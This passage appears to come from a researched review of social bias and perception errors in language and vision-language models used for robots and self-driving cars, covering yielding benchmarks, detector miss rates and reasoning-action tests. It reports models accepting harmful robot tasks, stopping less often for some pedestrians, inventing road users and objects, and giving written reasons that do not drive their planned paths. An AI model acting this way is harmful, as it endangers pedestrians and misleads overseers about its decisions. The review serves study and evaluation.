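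Mistral 7B tended to do the reverse and gave most of the work to the less dominant group. For the heavy box, it preferred disabled people by 0.33. It also preferred other age descriptions, such as "child" or "elderly", to "an adult" by an average of 0.46. No familiar stereotype holds that adults are unsuited to carrying heavy boxes, so a likelier explanation is that the model favoured certain phrases as continuations of the sentence, whatever they implied about lifting. If so, some of the apparent discrimination in the other tasks may also come from the wording. Azeem and colleagues did not test this.

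The audit's second part tested four chatbots available in December 2023 on harmful instructions. Each rated whether a robot could and should carry out tasks that ranged from theft to political oppression. All four rejected some tasks but accepted moving people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, into a corner, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the owners had agreed. Three of the four also rated it feasible to send criminals to a separate line at the entrance of a secure building. The robot would have had only its cameras and conversation to identify criminals, so in practice it would have had to guess from traits such as appearance. Each chatbot rated each list of tasks only once, so the exact number of failures is uncertain.

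### Objections to the audit

Both language models in the discrimination tests were already outdated when the journal version came out. OpenAI no longer offers access to text-davinci-003, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment. The specific numbers are therefore not reliable evidence about a robot built today, and nobody appears to have repeated the same tasks with current models.

Another objection is that the prompts forced the model to describe a stranger's security risk as low, medium or high, with no option to say the risk was unknown. A person who had to complete the same sentence might also fall back on a stereotype they would never act on. The forced choice explains why the model gave an answer at all, but not why the answer changed with the label, since the options were the same for every label. SayCan's rule also forces a choice, because the robot must take the action with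 the highest score, so the audit is a fair test of robots built that way. A better design would add an option such as asking the person how close the robot should stand.

No robot moved in either part of the audit, and no person was present. In a complete system, sensors and other software would also affect the action, and a safety layer might block it, so whether the label still mattered would depend on the design. In the spilled-drink example, the language model's prediction alone decided what the robot fetched, so a label that changed the prediction could have changed the action. Researchers have also asked models whether a car should yield to pedestrians who differ only in their description, which is closer to a decision with immediate physical consequences.

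Azeem and colleagues argue that labels such as religion or nationality can reach a robot's prompt even if its designer never meant to include them. A person may mention being autistic in conversation, and the robot may store that and use it in every later decision. The robot may overhear people describing someone and pick up their prejudices. A user may put the label in a request, such as asking the robot to take the order of "the Chinese customer". Finally, computer vision software may guess a person's traits from their appearance. If it wrongly labeled a Black British man as Nigerian, the language model would apply its associations with Nigerians to him.

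This answer is convincing for systems that turn a scene into words, because captions often mention age, sex and ethnicity. Removing those words would be a simple fix for such systems, but it wouldn't help with a model that takes the image directly, as CLIP did in the blocks experiment. Azeem and colleagues expect the same biases when a person's identity is visible but not stated in words, and they leave testing this to future work.

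### Stereotypes in newer models

Newer evidence partly addresses the objection about age, though it comes from text alone. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the model invented the rest. Other language models then extracted the character's remaining traits from the story.

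Le Jeune and colleagues measured how much a fixed trait $a$ raised the share of characters with another trait $b$:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, meaning the first trait made the second at least twice as common. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. For instance, 12 of the 23 models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often. Larger and more capable models did no better.

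These models were free to write anything, so a forced choice cannot explain the result. Multiple-choice tests may make current models look less biased than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of social bias, yet every model in the study produced stereotypes in its stories. An engineer who relied on a test like BBQ could wrongly conclude that current models no longer stereotype people.

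However, a model writing a story may use stock characters because fiction does, not because it would predict the same things about a real person. A lift of 2 can also be a small change, such as from 2% of characters to 4%. Most of the harmful pairs concerned work, education and income, which have little to do with how close a robot should stand. The study therefore shows that recent models still produce stereotypes, but not that these stereotypes would change a robot's movements.

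The language of the prompt matters more directly for robots. About half of the harmful pairs a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. For example, the models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages they associated with developing countries. A manufacturer that tested a hospital robot only in English could miss stereotypes that appear when the robot works in Hindi. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful pairs, but encouraging them to write diverse characters did not.

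### Longer reasoning about unexpected people

A stereotype can also affect how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. People tend to be slower when the sorting rule goes against a common association. Lee and Lai told five models to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then gave them a name such as Steve. They counted the tokens of reasoning each model wrote before answering, as a substitute for response time.

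OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the association. Three of the other models also used more in most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer in the race and gender tests, often after identifying what the test was for. All five models used more tokens when the rule paired old people with pleasant words and young people with unpleasant ones.

*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) compares this to people, who respond faster when an answer comes to mind easily. But the models also reasoned for longer when they had to pair insects with pleasant words, so the test detects any association learned from text, harmful or not. The human test is also disputed. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of more than 100,000 sessions, which suggests that scores depend more on people's deliberate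 efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. The models' token counts do differ, but this is weak evidence that the models hold anything like a human prejudice.

The delay could matter for a robot even if the final answer is correct. If a query that normally takes four seconds took 53% longer because the person didn't fit a stereotype, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel another 2.1 metres before it got the answer. Lee and Lai tested words and names, so nobody knows whether a real scene would produce such a delay.

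Refusals also depended on whether the rule matched the stereotype. 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came when the rule matched it. Nearly all refusals were in the tests about race. Safety training can therefore create differences of its own, and a robot whose model refused to answer about some people would have to stop or use a simpler rule for them.

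*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering cut implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied with the model and the type of bias. A robot close to people often has no time to reason before acting, so if the same pattern holds for robots, the decisions they make fastest would also be the most biased.

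Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that removing old stereotypes would not be enough either. They had models allocate tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in any way. The models developed new biases about these groups and divided the work less fairly than human participants did. A warehouse robot that assigned jobs and learned from the results might similarly come to favour the day shift over the night shift, even if nobody had written a stereotype about either.

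## Do vehicles yield differently depending on who is crossing?

Small language models change their answer about whether a car should stop when only the description of the pedestrian changes, sometimes by a large margin. Nobody appears to have shown that a vehicle on the road does the same, but a car that stops less often for some people could injure them. Separately, the software that detects pedestrians in camera images misses children far more often than adults. This could also make cars yield to children less often, but the cause would be failed detection rather than a language model's assumptions about people.

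The main evidence on decisions comes from FairYield, a benchmark that Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. Field studies in the United States had found that human drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians. To see whether models behave similarly, the researchers built one test for models that read text and another for models that take images.

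### Changing only the description

Yoldas and colleagues started with 23,812 images from cars' cameras, each with exactly one annotated pedestrian. The images came from JAAD and PIE, the two datasets used for the crossing task, and a third dataset, nuImages. For the text test, the researchers picked 3,346 images in which someone near the car meant to cross, using the next frame to confirm that the person started crossing. The vision-language model Qwen-3-VL then described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers removed every mention of the pedestrian's gender and dropped scenes whose text implied that the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

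Each model received every scene once as written and again with each of 46 descriptions of the pedestrian, covering gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and wealth. Other versions combined two descriptions, such as gender and age. The total was about 584,000 cases, and any two versions of the same scene form a counterfactual pair. The model's decision was the answer, stop or don't stop, to which it gave the higher probability.

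Qwen-3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, was by far the most sensitive to the descriptions. It stopped in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender, but in 61% when the text described the pedestrian as female. This description changed the decision in nearly a thousand scenes. When the text described the pedestrian as "paralysed", Qwen-3 stopped in 10% of scenes.

The other three models stopped almost every time. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability description. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. GPT-4o, the only large model in the test, had stopping rates that differed between groups by about half a percentage point. For example, it stopped less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones.

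The low yielding rates for paralysed pedestrians may arise because a model predicts that a paralysed person won't step into the road and that the car therefore needn't stop, even though the text describes someone trying to cross, possibly in a wheelchair. This mistake would be dangerous, because someone who moves slowly needs the car to wait longer. The same mistake can't explain why Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest rates for people who were "nonspeaking" or had ADHD, since neither is a reason for a car not to stop.

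Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer, so the gap between 61% and 92% may overstate the effect of the word "female". Comparing two similar descriptions is fairer. Qwen-3 stopped significantly less often for women than for men, so at least part of the gap depends on which gender the text gives. Mistral, by contrast, stopped less often when the text gave no gender.

As in the robot audit, acting on the most probable answer can exaggerate or hide a small difference in probability. If a description lowers the probability of "stop" by 0.10, a model that starts at 0.55 in every scene would go from always stopping to never stopping, while a model that starts at 0.95 would still stop every time. Qwen-3's large swings may be partly due to its top answers often being close in probability, and GPT-4o's steady record could hide shifts of this size.

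GPT-4o's differences are too small to be strong evidence that the descriptions affect its decisions. Half a percentage point is about 16 of the 3,157 scenes, and the study made many comparisons. The disability category alone has 14 versions of each scene, which make 91 pairs. If the descriptions had no effect, about one pair in 20 would still pass the study's test of statistical significance by chance.

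### Comparing groups in images

It is easy to change one word in a text, but hard to photograph the same street twice with only the pedestrian's skin tone different. For images, Yoldas and colleagues therefore relied on the model's own judgements:

1. They asked the model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. They kept only the images where the model answered yes to both.
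2. For those images, they asked whether the car should stop, with yes or no as the only options.
3. In separate prompts, they asked the model to choose the pedestrian's most likely gender, ethnicity, religion and so on from a list.
4. They compared how often the model had answered "yes" in step 2 for each group it had chosen in step 3.

If a model has already determined that the car must stop, its decision should not depend on who the pedestrian is.

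| Image model | Median yield rate across groups | Differences between the groups the model assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black and Southeast Asian 20%; White, Hispanic and East Asian 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Fair skin 7%, brown skin 6%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

The overall rates are a bigger problem than the gaps. For each of these images, the model had just answered that the car needed to stop. When then asked whether the car should stop, LLaVA-NeXT almost always answered no, and Qwen-3-VL answered no about 70% of the time. A car that followed these answers would be dangerous to everyone. It is also doubtful that the answers measure a driving decision, because a model that contradicts itself this often may be responding to the wording of the question.

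Yoldas and colleagues describe Qwen-2.5-VL's yield rate as rising with the whiteness of the skin and compare this with the bias of human drivers. The ends of the scale fit that description, but the middle doesn't, because the rate for "brown" skin was higher than the rate for "medium". The scene could also have produced the gap. Let $g$ be the group the model assigns and $c$ the lighting. If the decision depends only on the lighting, the yield rate for a group is

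$$P(\text{stop} \mid g) = \sum_c P(\text{stop} \mid c)\,P(c \mid g)$$

The reported gap alone can't establish discrimination, because lighting could also produce it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model answers "stop" in 10% of bright scenes and never in dim ones, whoever is crossing. Suppose also that 70% of the pedestrians it labels fair-skinned are in bright scenes, and that everyone it labels dark-skinned is in a dim one, where all skin looks darker. The yield rates would then be 7% and 0%, as in the study, without any bias in the decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the image test is less robust than the text test and that scene context may influence it.

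The gender labels may also be wrong. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small models, including Qwen-2.5-VL, on pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to tell. When the models had to guess, they mostly answered "male". Qwen-2.5-VL did so for 88% of the hairdressers and all the waiters. The image test in FairYield offered "unclear" as an option, which should reduce such guesses. But if some of the people Qwen-3-VL labelled male were too far away to make out, distance could explain part of its lower yield rate for men.

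The biases also differ in direction between models. Qwen-2.5-VL never stopped for people it labelled dark-skinned, while SPHINX stopped twice as often for people it labelled Black as for those it labelled White. Qwen-3 stopped less often for women than for men in the text test, and the related Qwen-3-VL did the reverse with images. If the models had inherited the habits of American drivers, as the study's title suggests they can, their biases should be more alike. The results are better evidence that a pedestrian's description can sway these models than that their biases come from human driving.

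Paired images would be a stronger test, and the editing tools for making them now exist. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a method for editing only the face in a real photograph, designed to keep the pose, clothing and background fixed. But when a pedestrian seen from a car is 60 pixels tall in the image, the head is only about eight pixels tall, so the editor would have to change the whole figure. *GeoBiaset* (2026) does this for photographs of places, with 28 versions of the same scene that vary the person's race, gender and attire, but warns that the background may shift between versions. A researcher would have to check that such a shift didn't cause any difference in the model's answers.

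Researchers could run the same comparison on a model that plans a path. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports edits to driving scenes, including 145 that added a pedestrian, and measures how the planned path changes. Successful pedestrian edits shortened the path or added braking. The next step would be to add two different pedestrians at the same spot and compare the braking.

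### When captions mention gender unasked

The text test deliberately puts a label in the prompt, but some experimental driving systems rely on captions, which could add a label that nobody requested. Yoldas and colleagues told Qwen-3-VL to focus on the pedestrian's movements and not to use other words for pedestrians. The model still described the pedestrian as female 55 times and as male 203 times.

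If 45% of the 3,346 pedestrians were women, about the share in other street images that researchers have labelled by gender, then the captions mentioned gender for roughly 4% of the women. If Qwen-3 made the decisions, its yield rate for those women would fall from 92% to 61%. This would probably lower the rate for women as a whole by about one percentage point, much less than the headline gap of 31 points. A captioning model without the instruction might mention gender more often and do more harm.

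The uneven numbers for men and women suggest that a captioning model is more likely to mention gender for some people than for others. Race shows a similar pattern. *VisBias* (2025) collected 11,200 descriptions of people from each of several image models and found that the words "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of those groups, while "White" was much rarer in descriptions of white people. The word "muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people. If a planner stopped less often whenever the text mentioned any ethnicity, groups whose ethnicity is mentioned more often would be at a disadvantage, even if the planner treated all ethnic labels alike.

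Newer models may leave such labels out of their output but still encode the information internally. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that three of their four models almost never mentioned gender when asked what an ambiguous figure was doing. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers male. The models' internal activations still carried gender associations, which sometimes leaned female even when the model answered "male" after being forced to guess. A neutral caption protects a planner that uses only the caption, but not necessarily one that takes its input from the image model's activations, as vision-language-action models do.

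GPT-4o refused to name the gender or ethnicity of people in the images, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave those traits out of the image test. The refusal prevents one kind of misuse, but the model's stopping decisions could still depend on those traits, and an auditor can't use this method to find out. An auditor could use paired images instead, because they would already know which feature had changed.

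### From the benchmark to a moving car

No car used any of these answers. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and none of the models had been trained specifically to drive. Yoldas and colleagues chose small models partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a vehicle. Training on driving data could weaken a bias learned from text or add a new one, but FairYield can't distinguish these possibilities because it did not test a driving model.

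The inputs were also single images or short texts. A moving car receives new images many times a second, so a random error may not matter if the next answer is right. But repetition doesn't correct a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction. If the caption for every frame describes someone as paralysed, the planner could decide each time not to stop.

How much a biased answer affects driving depends on the car's design. Waymo's vision-language model only supplies hints, and according to Understanding AI it processes the scene as a whole, while the fast sensor module breaks it into individual objects. A pedestrian in the road would therefore still register as an object to avoid, and the safety layer should reject a path that would hit them, whatever the vision-language model contributes. An end-to-end network without such a layer has fewer safeguards against the error. Even then,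 a biased written answer might not affect braking, since Alpamayo's planned path barely depended on its written reasoning.

The safety layer offers less protection to someone still waiting at the kerb, because driving past them isn't a collision. Whether the car stops therefore depends on whether it predicts that they will cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes a test by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who took one step onto a crosswalk and then stood still. Waymo's cars often didn't stop. The company replied that its cars consider signs of a pedestrian's intent, such as forward motion, as well as the speed and proximity of other vehicles.

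That test found no evidence that the cars treated anyone differently because of their group, but it did show that a robotaxi has some discretion about whom to stop for. A prior about people could influence how the car uses that discretion. In a car with a working safety layer, the most likely harm from a biased prior would therefore be a longer wait rather than a collision. Yoldas and colleagues point out that waiting can also be dangerous, because impatient people take more risks when they cross.

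### People whom the detector misses

A low yield rate for some group does not have to come from a biased decision. The car may not have detected the person at all. If a car never yields to someone it hasn't detected, the yield rate for group $g$ is

$$P(\text{yield} \mid g) = P(\text{detected} \mid g) \times P(\text{yield} \mid \text{detected}, g)$$

FairYield's text test measures only the second factor, because the text always states that a pedestrian is there. The first factor depends on the detector, software that draws a box around each person in the image. A typical detector learns from labelled images rather than from text, so its errors don't come from a language model's expectations about people, and changing the prompt would not fix them.

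Detectors have been known to perform worse on children since at least 2019, when Martim Brandão, who also co-wrote FairYield, reported a clear gap in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*. The most detailed later study is *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets and labelled the images by hand for age and gender. One dataset already had skin-tone labels. The table shows the average share of people the detectors missed.

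| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Suppose a car yields to 90% of the people it detects, adults and children alike. With these detection rates, it would yield to about 69% of adults but only 50% of children, even though its decision to yield to someone it had detected would not depend on age.

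All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and better detectors did not close the gap. Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. PRNet, which was far less accurate, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. Li and colleagues suggest this is because children take up fewer pixels and detectors have trouble with small objects. The sample included only 591 children, and the percentages imply that about 70 of them appeared at night, so the night figure for children is imprecise.

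The first version of the study reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. The revised version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaced that figure with an average gap of 0.4 points in the opposite direction. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points, and none of the four detectors designed for pedestrians showed a significant gap.

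Other recent findings on skin tone are also inconsistent. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLO11, on two photo datasets and found no significant bias by gender, ethnicity or skin tone. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. Detection was more accurate for people with darker skin on these images, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset.

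Xiang and colleagues examined whether differences in how much of the body was visible could explain the gap. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, they found no significant difference between skin tones in images that showed most of the person's body. A gap in the full set may therefore arise because people in one group are more often standing behind something or lying down in the photographs. Lighting poses the same kind of problem in FairYield's image test. Xiang and colleagues studied only adults, so they can't confirm or contradict the gap for children.

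Posture also matters. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities and found biases against people seen from the side and people whose legs were parallel. Detectors therefore tend to do worse on the pedestrians whose next move matters most, because people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side and people waiting at the kerb usually stand with their legs together.

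Every miss rate also depends on the minimum confidence score that the engineer requires before the car treats a detector's box as a person. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.75, the share of pedestrians missed rose from 7% to 61% for one detector, ALFNet, and from 1% to 11% for another, Cascade R-CNN. A low threshold finds more people, but it also produces more false alarms and needless braking.

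These tests all used camera images. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures shape with its own laser light. Skin tone and darkness should affect those sensors much less, although a child is still a smaller target than an adult. Waymo's two accounts of its system don't include detection rates by age, so it is unclear how much of the gap for children remains when a car combines cameras, lidar and radar.

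## Do the models report what they see or what they expect?

A language model can describe a person who isn't there, which is the opposite of a detector missing a child. It can also attribute to a real person an intention that nothing in the picture supports, or explain a movement with a reason that had no influence on it. Small open models often make all three mistakes. Leading models describe simple pictures far better, but most of the driving tests don't include these models.

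Each kind of mistake needs a different test. If a model reports a cyclist who isn't there, checking the image is enough to show the error. Testing a claim about what a person intends requires knowing what that person did next. If the model gives a reason for its path, the test is to change that reason and see whether the path changes too.

### Answers without a picture

The simplest test is to remove the image. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 road images. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. A program derived the right answers from the images' existing labels, so an answer counted as right if it matched the program's rule.

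The blank-image test keeps the same question but replaces the road image with an empty one, so the only justified reply is that there isn't enough information to answer. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked for a short explanation as well as an answer, the models sometimes refused, but they often gave confident driving advice. Even with the real image, their wrong answers mostly came with general safety rules or invented details, such as a wet road. If a car's camera failed, a model like this might keep describing a plausible street.

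How well a model can guess also depends on the questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports a similar test with 960 multiple-choice questions unrelated to driving. Accuracy was 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it, and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, fell from 88% to 54%. But in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of one set of questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. A high score without the image therefore partly reflects questions whose wording makes the answer easy to guess, and a careful author can write questions that require the image.

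In the altered-weather test, Gangisetty and colleagues took 24 photographs of clear days and used software to add fog, rain or snow without changing the street. The models changed their answers between the original and altered photographs in 13% to 39% of pairs. A low figure suggests that a model isn't using the image, but even a perfect model would keep some answers, because fog doesn't change whether someone is standing on the crossing. The measure also counts every change, whether right or wrong.

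On the unaltered photographs, all six models did better on night scenes than on clear days. Moondream, the smallest, was right 80% of the time at night and 37% on clear days. A model that always recommends headlights and caution would produce this pattern, because that advice is usually right at night.

Some models also lean towards one answer whatever the picture shows. On questions about where road users were at junctions, what they would do and what the car should do, Moondream answered "yes" in 92% of the cases where that was right and 86% of the cases where it was wrong, excluding unclear replies. Its "yes" was only 1.08 times as likely when the correct answer was yes as when it was no. In the braking example, evidence this weak should raise a prior of 0.30 only to 0.32. A "yes" from Qwen2.5-VL, the best model on these questions, was 4.3 times as likely when it was right, about as informative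 as the pedestrian turning towards the road.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The published figures imply that "yes" was the right answer to about a quarter of the junction questions, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 75%. Five of the six models scored less than that.

The last test negates the questions, for example by asking whether a pedestrian is *not* present instead of whether one is. On the weather questions, the models gave consistent answers to harmless rewordings 79% to 87% of the time. But five of the six got only 37% to 52% of the negated questions right, which is about chance. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, got 73%. If a model ignored "not" completely, its score on negated questions would be 100% minus its ordinary score. For Moondream that would be 40%, close to the 37% it got.

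Engineers can keep negated questions out of a prompt, but keeping negation out of captions is harder, since "no pedestrians on the crossing" is a natural way to describe an empty road. If the planner that reads the caption also mishandles negation, it could take this to mean that pedestrians are present.

### Invented road users and actions

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined the text that driving models write before they plan a path, which can show what a model writes unprompted in a way that a question with two possible answers can't. Each scene, built in a driving simulator, had clear weather, no other traffic and one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian standing in the lane, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second, a stopped car or a stop sign. Any other road user in the text was therefore invented. Three commercial language models labelled each text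 by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples.

The table shows how often the text contained something invented. The ranges cover three distances from the car, from more than 20 metres to less than 10.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 50–72% | 19–21% | 17–19% |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 32–55% | 2–3% | 2–4% |
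| Stopped car in the car's lane | 0–31% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 2–39% | 0–40% | 1–22% |

Most of the things invented by ORION, an openly available driving model, were vehicles. When ORION was between 10 and 20 metres from a pedestrian in its lane, its text mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time and contained something invented 60% of the time. The figures exclude one phantom car, always 30 metres ahead, which the text mentioned so regularly that Nguyen and colleagues filtered it out. ORION's developers had trained it on this simulator, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result, but they may explain some errors by the two Alpamayo models, which Nvidia trained on real recordings.

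The stopped car in the next lane produced a different kind of error. The Alpamayo models usually described a car that was there but got its action wrong, for instance by describing a white sedan as overtaking when it wasn't. Describing a standing pedestrian as stepping off the kerb would be the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give no separate rate for pedestrians' intentions, which are harder to score than actions. A picture can refute the claim that a car is overtaking, but not the claim that a man means to wait. Even his crossing afterwards wouldn't refute it, because he may have changed his mind.

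Tests of crossing prediction score only the outcome, so a model can get full marks for "she will cross because she is looking at us" when the woman is looking at her phone, as long as she crosses. A simulator can help because its script fixes what each pedestrian is going to do, but someone would still need to check separately whether the cue named in the text was visible.

### Requests for things that are absent

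A user's request can also give a household robot false expectations. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models a task and a written list of the objects in the room, and asked for the goals that a robot should pursue. Because the models had the list, they did not need to see anything. The study then created mismatches in four ways: mentioning an irrelevant object that wasn't in the room, removing an object that the task needed, replacing the names of objects with synonyms, or swapping the whole room for an unrelated one. This produced 2,574 prompts.

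Models invented objects most often when the room was swapped for one that didn't match the task. In the harder of two simulated households, 37% of the objects in GPT-4o's goals did not exist after the swap, compared with 1% when the room matched. The figure after the swap was 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the group, and it exceeded 50% for several small models. One model was asked to put a book on the shelf in a room that contained only a scanner, a table and a floor, and it included both the book and the shelf in its goal. The results for synonyms are less worrying. Chakraborty and colleagues counted "bucket" as an invented object if the object was listed as a "pail". That substitution could confuse the robot's software, but it doesn't involve a false belief about the room.

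A plan could also be wrong without including an invented object. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a room that had none, one model had the robot turn on the shower. Asked to pick up a cat and stroke it, another wrote that there was no cat and had the robot pick up a pair of trousers. These two models, Claude and Gemini, invented objects the least.

None of the tasks involved a person, but the same thing could happen with one. If a user asks a robot to hand a cup of tea to a grandmother who has left the room, the robot may choose the most likely substitute and give the tea to a visitor. This example is hypothetical, and the models are two generations old. The robot should ask what to do in such a case, but most of the models did not reliably decline tasks that couldn't be done.

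### Visual errors in leading models

Most of these tests use small open models, partly because a car or robot can run them on board and partly because researchers can examine their internal workings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a recent general test of the leading models. It gave 18 current models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

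The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but being right every time was harder. For each set, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four to each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92% of sets and Claude Fable 5.2 for 74%. On the purely visual sets, the figures were 90% and 62%. Users would normally see better rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

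About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%), and 16% of the failures involved a partly hidden object. All of these matter on a street, where the person at risk is often partly hidden by a vehicle. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a detail the researchers had changed. These answers are the study's clearest sign of expectation overriding evidence, but they were much rarer than visual errors. Language models classified the errors, so the percentages are approximate, though a second judge produced nearly the same figure for visual errors.

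Longer reasoning did little to make answers to visual questions more reliable. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its reliability by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. Repeating the question is also only a partial solution because, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

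Wrong answers also seldom came with a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a useful sign of error, even in Anthropic's models.

No question in the study tested a driving decision or a prediction about a person. But the study does show that the failures of 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how often today's best models misdescribe a simple scene, and that the remaining failures are concentrated in vision, the part a robot depends on most.

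### Does the written reason change the path?

A model can describe a pedestrian accurately and still plan its path for some other reason. Researchers test for this in one of two ways. They can keep the camera images, replace the model's written reasoning with different text, and see whether the planned path changes. Or they can delete an object from the images and have the model reason and plan again.

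Nguyen and colleagues replaced the models' text in simulation and found that ORION's text influenced the car's path, but not through its meaning. As a check, they first put each model's own text back in through the same procedure, which changed essentially nothing. On an empty road, they then gave ORION a text stating that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and that the car should stop. The car drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second compared with 6.5 when it used its own text. One of ORION's own texts slowed the car, but so did the same words in random order, and repeating the word "depicts" over and over slowed it about twice as much.

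Without this test, ORION would have looked like the most trustworthy of the three models. The action its text proposed matched the car's action 74% to 100% of the time, more often than for either Alpamayo model. The same images probably shape the text and the path separately, so the two agree although neither causes the other.

The meaning of a statement affected Alpamayo 1.5's driving plans. A false statement that a pedestrian was blocking the lane shortened its planned path by 0.35 metres over two seconds. When the simulated car followed such plans for 5.9 seconds, it travelled 15 metres less than usual.

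Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar edits on recordings of real driving. Any change of wording can nudge a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras:

$$\text{effect of an edit} = \frac{d(\text{edited text}) - d(\text{paraphrase})}{d(\text{blank cameras})}$$

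Here $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. A value of 100% would mean that the edit moved the path as far as losing sight of the road did. The percentages below are calculated from the distances that Manalu and colleagues report.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% |
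| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% |

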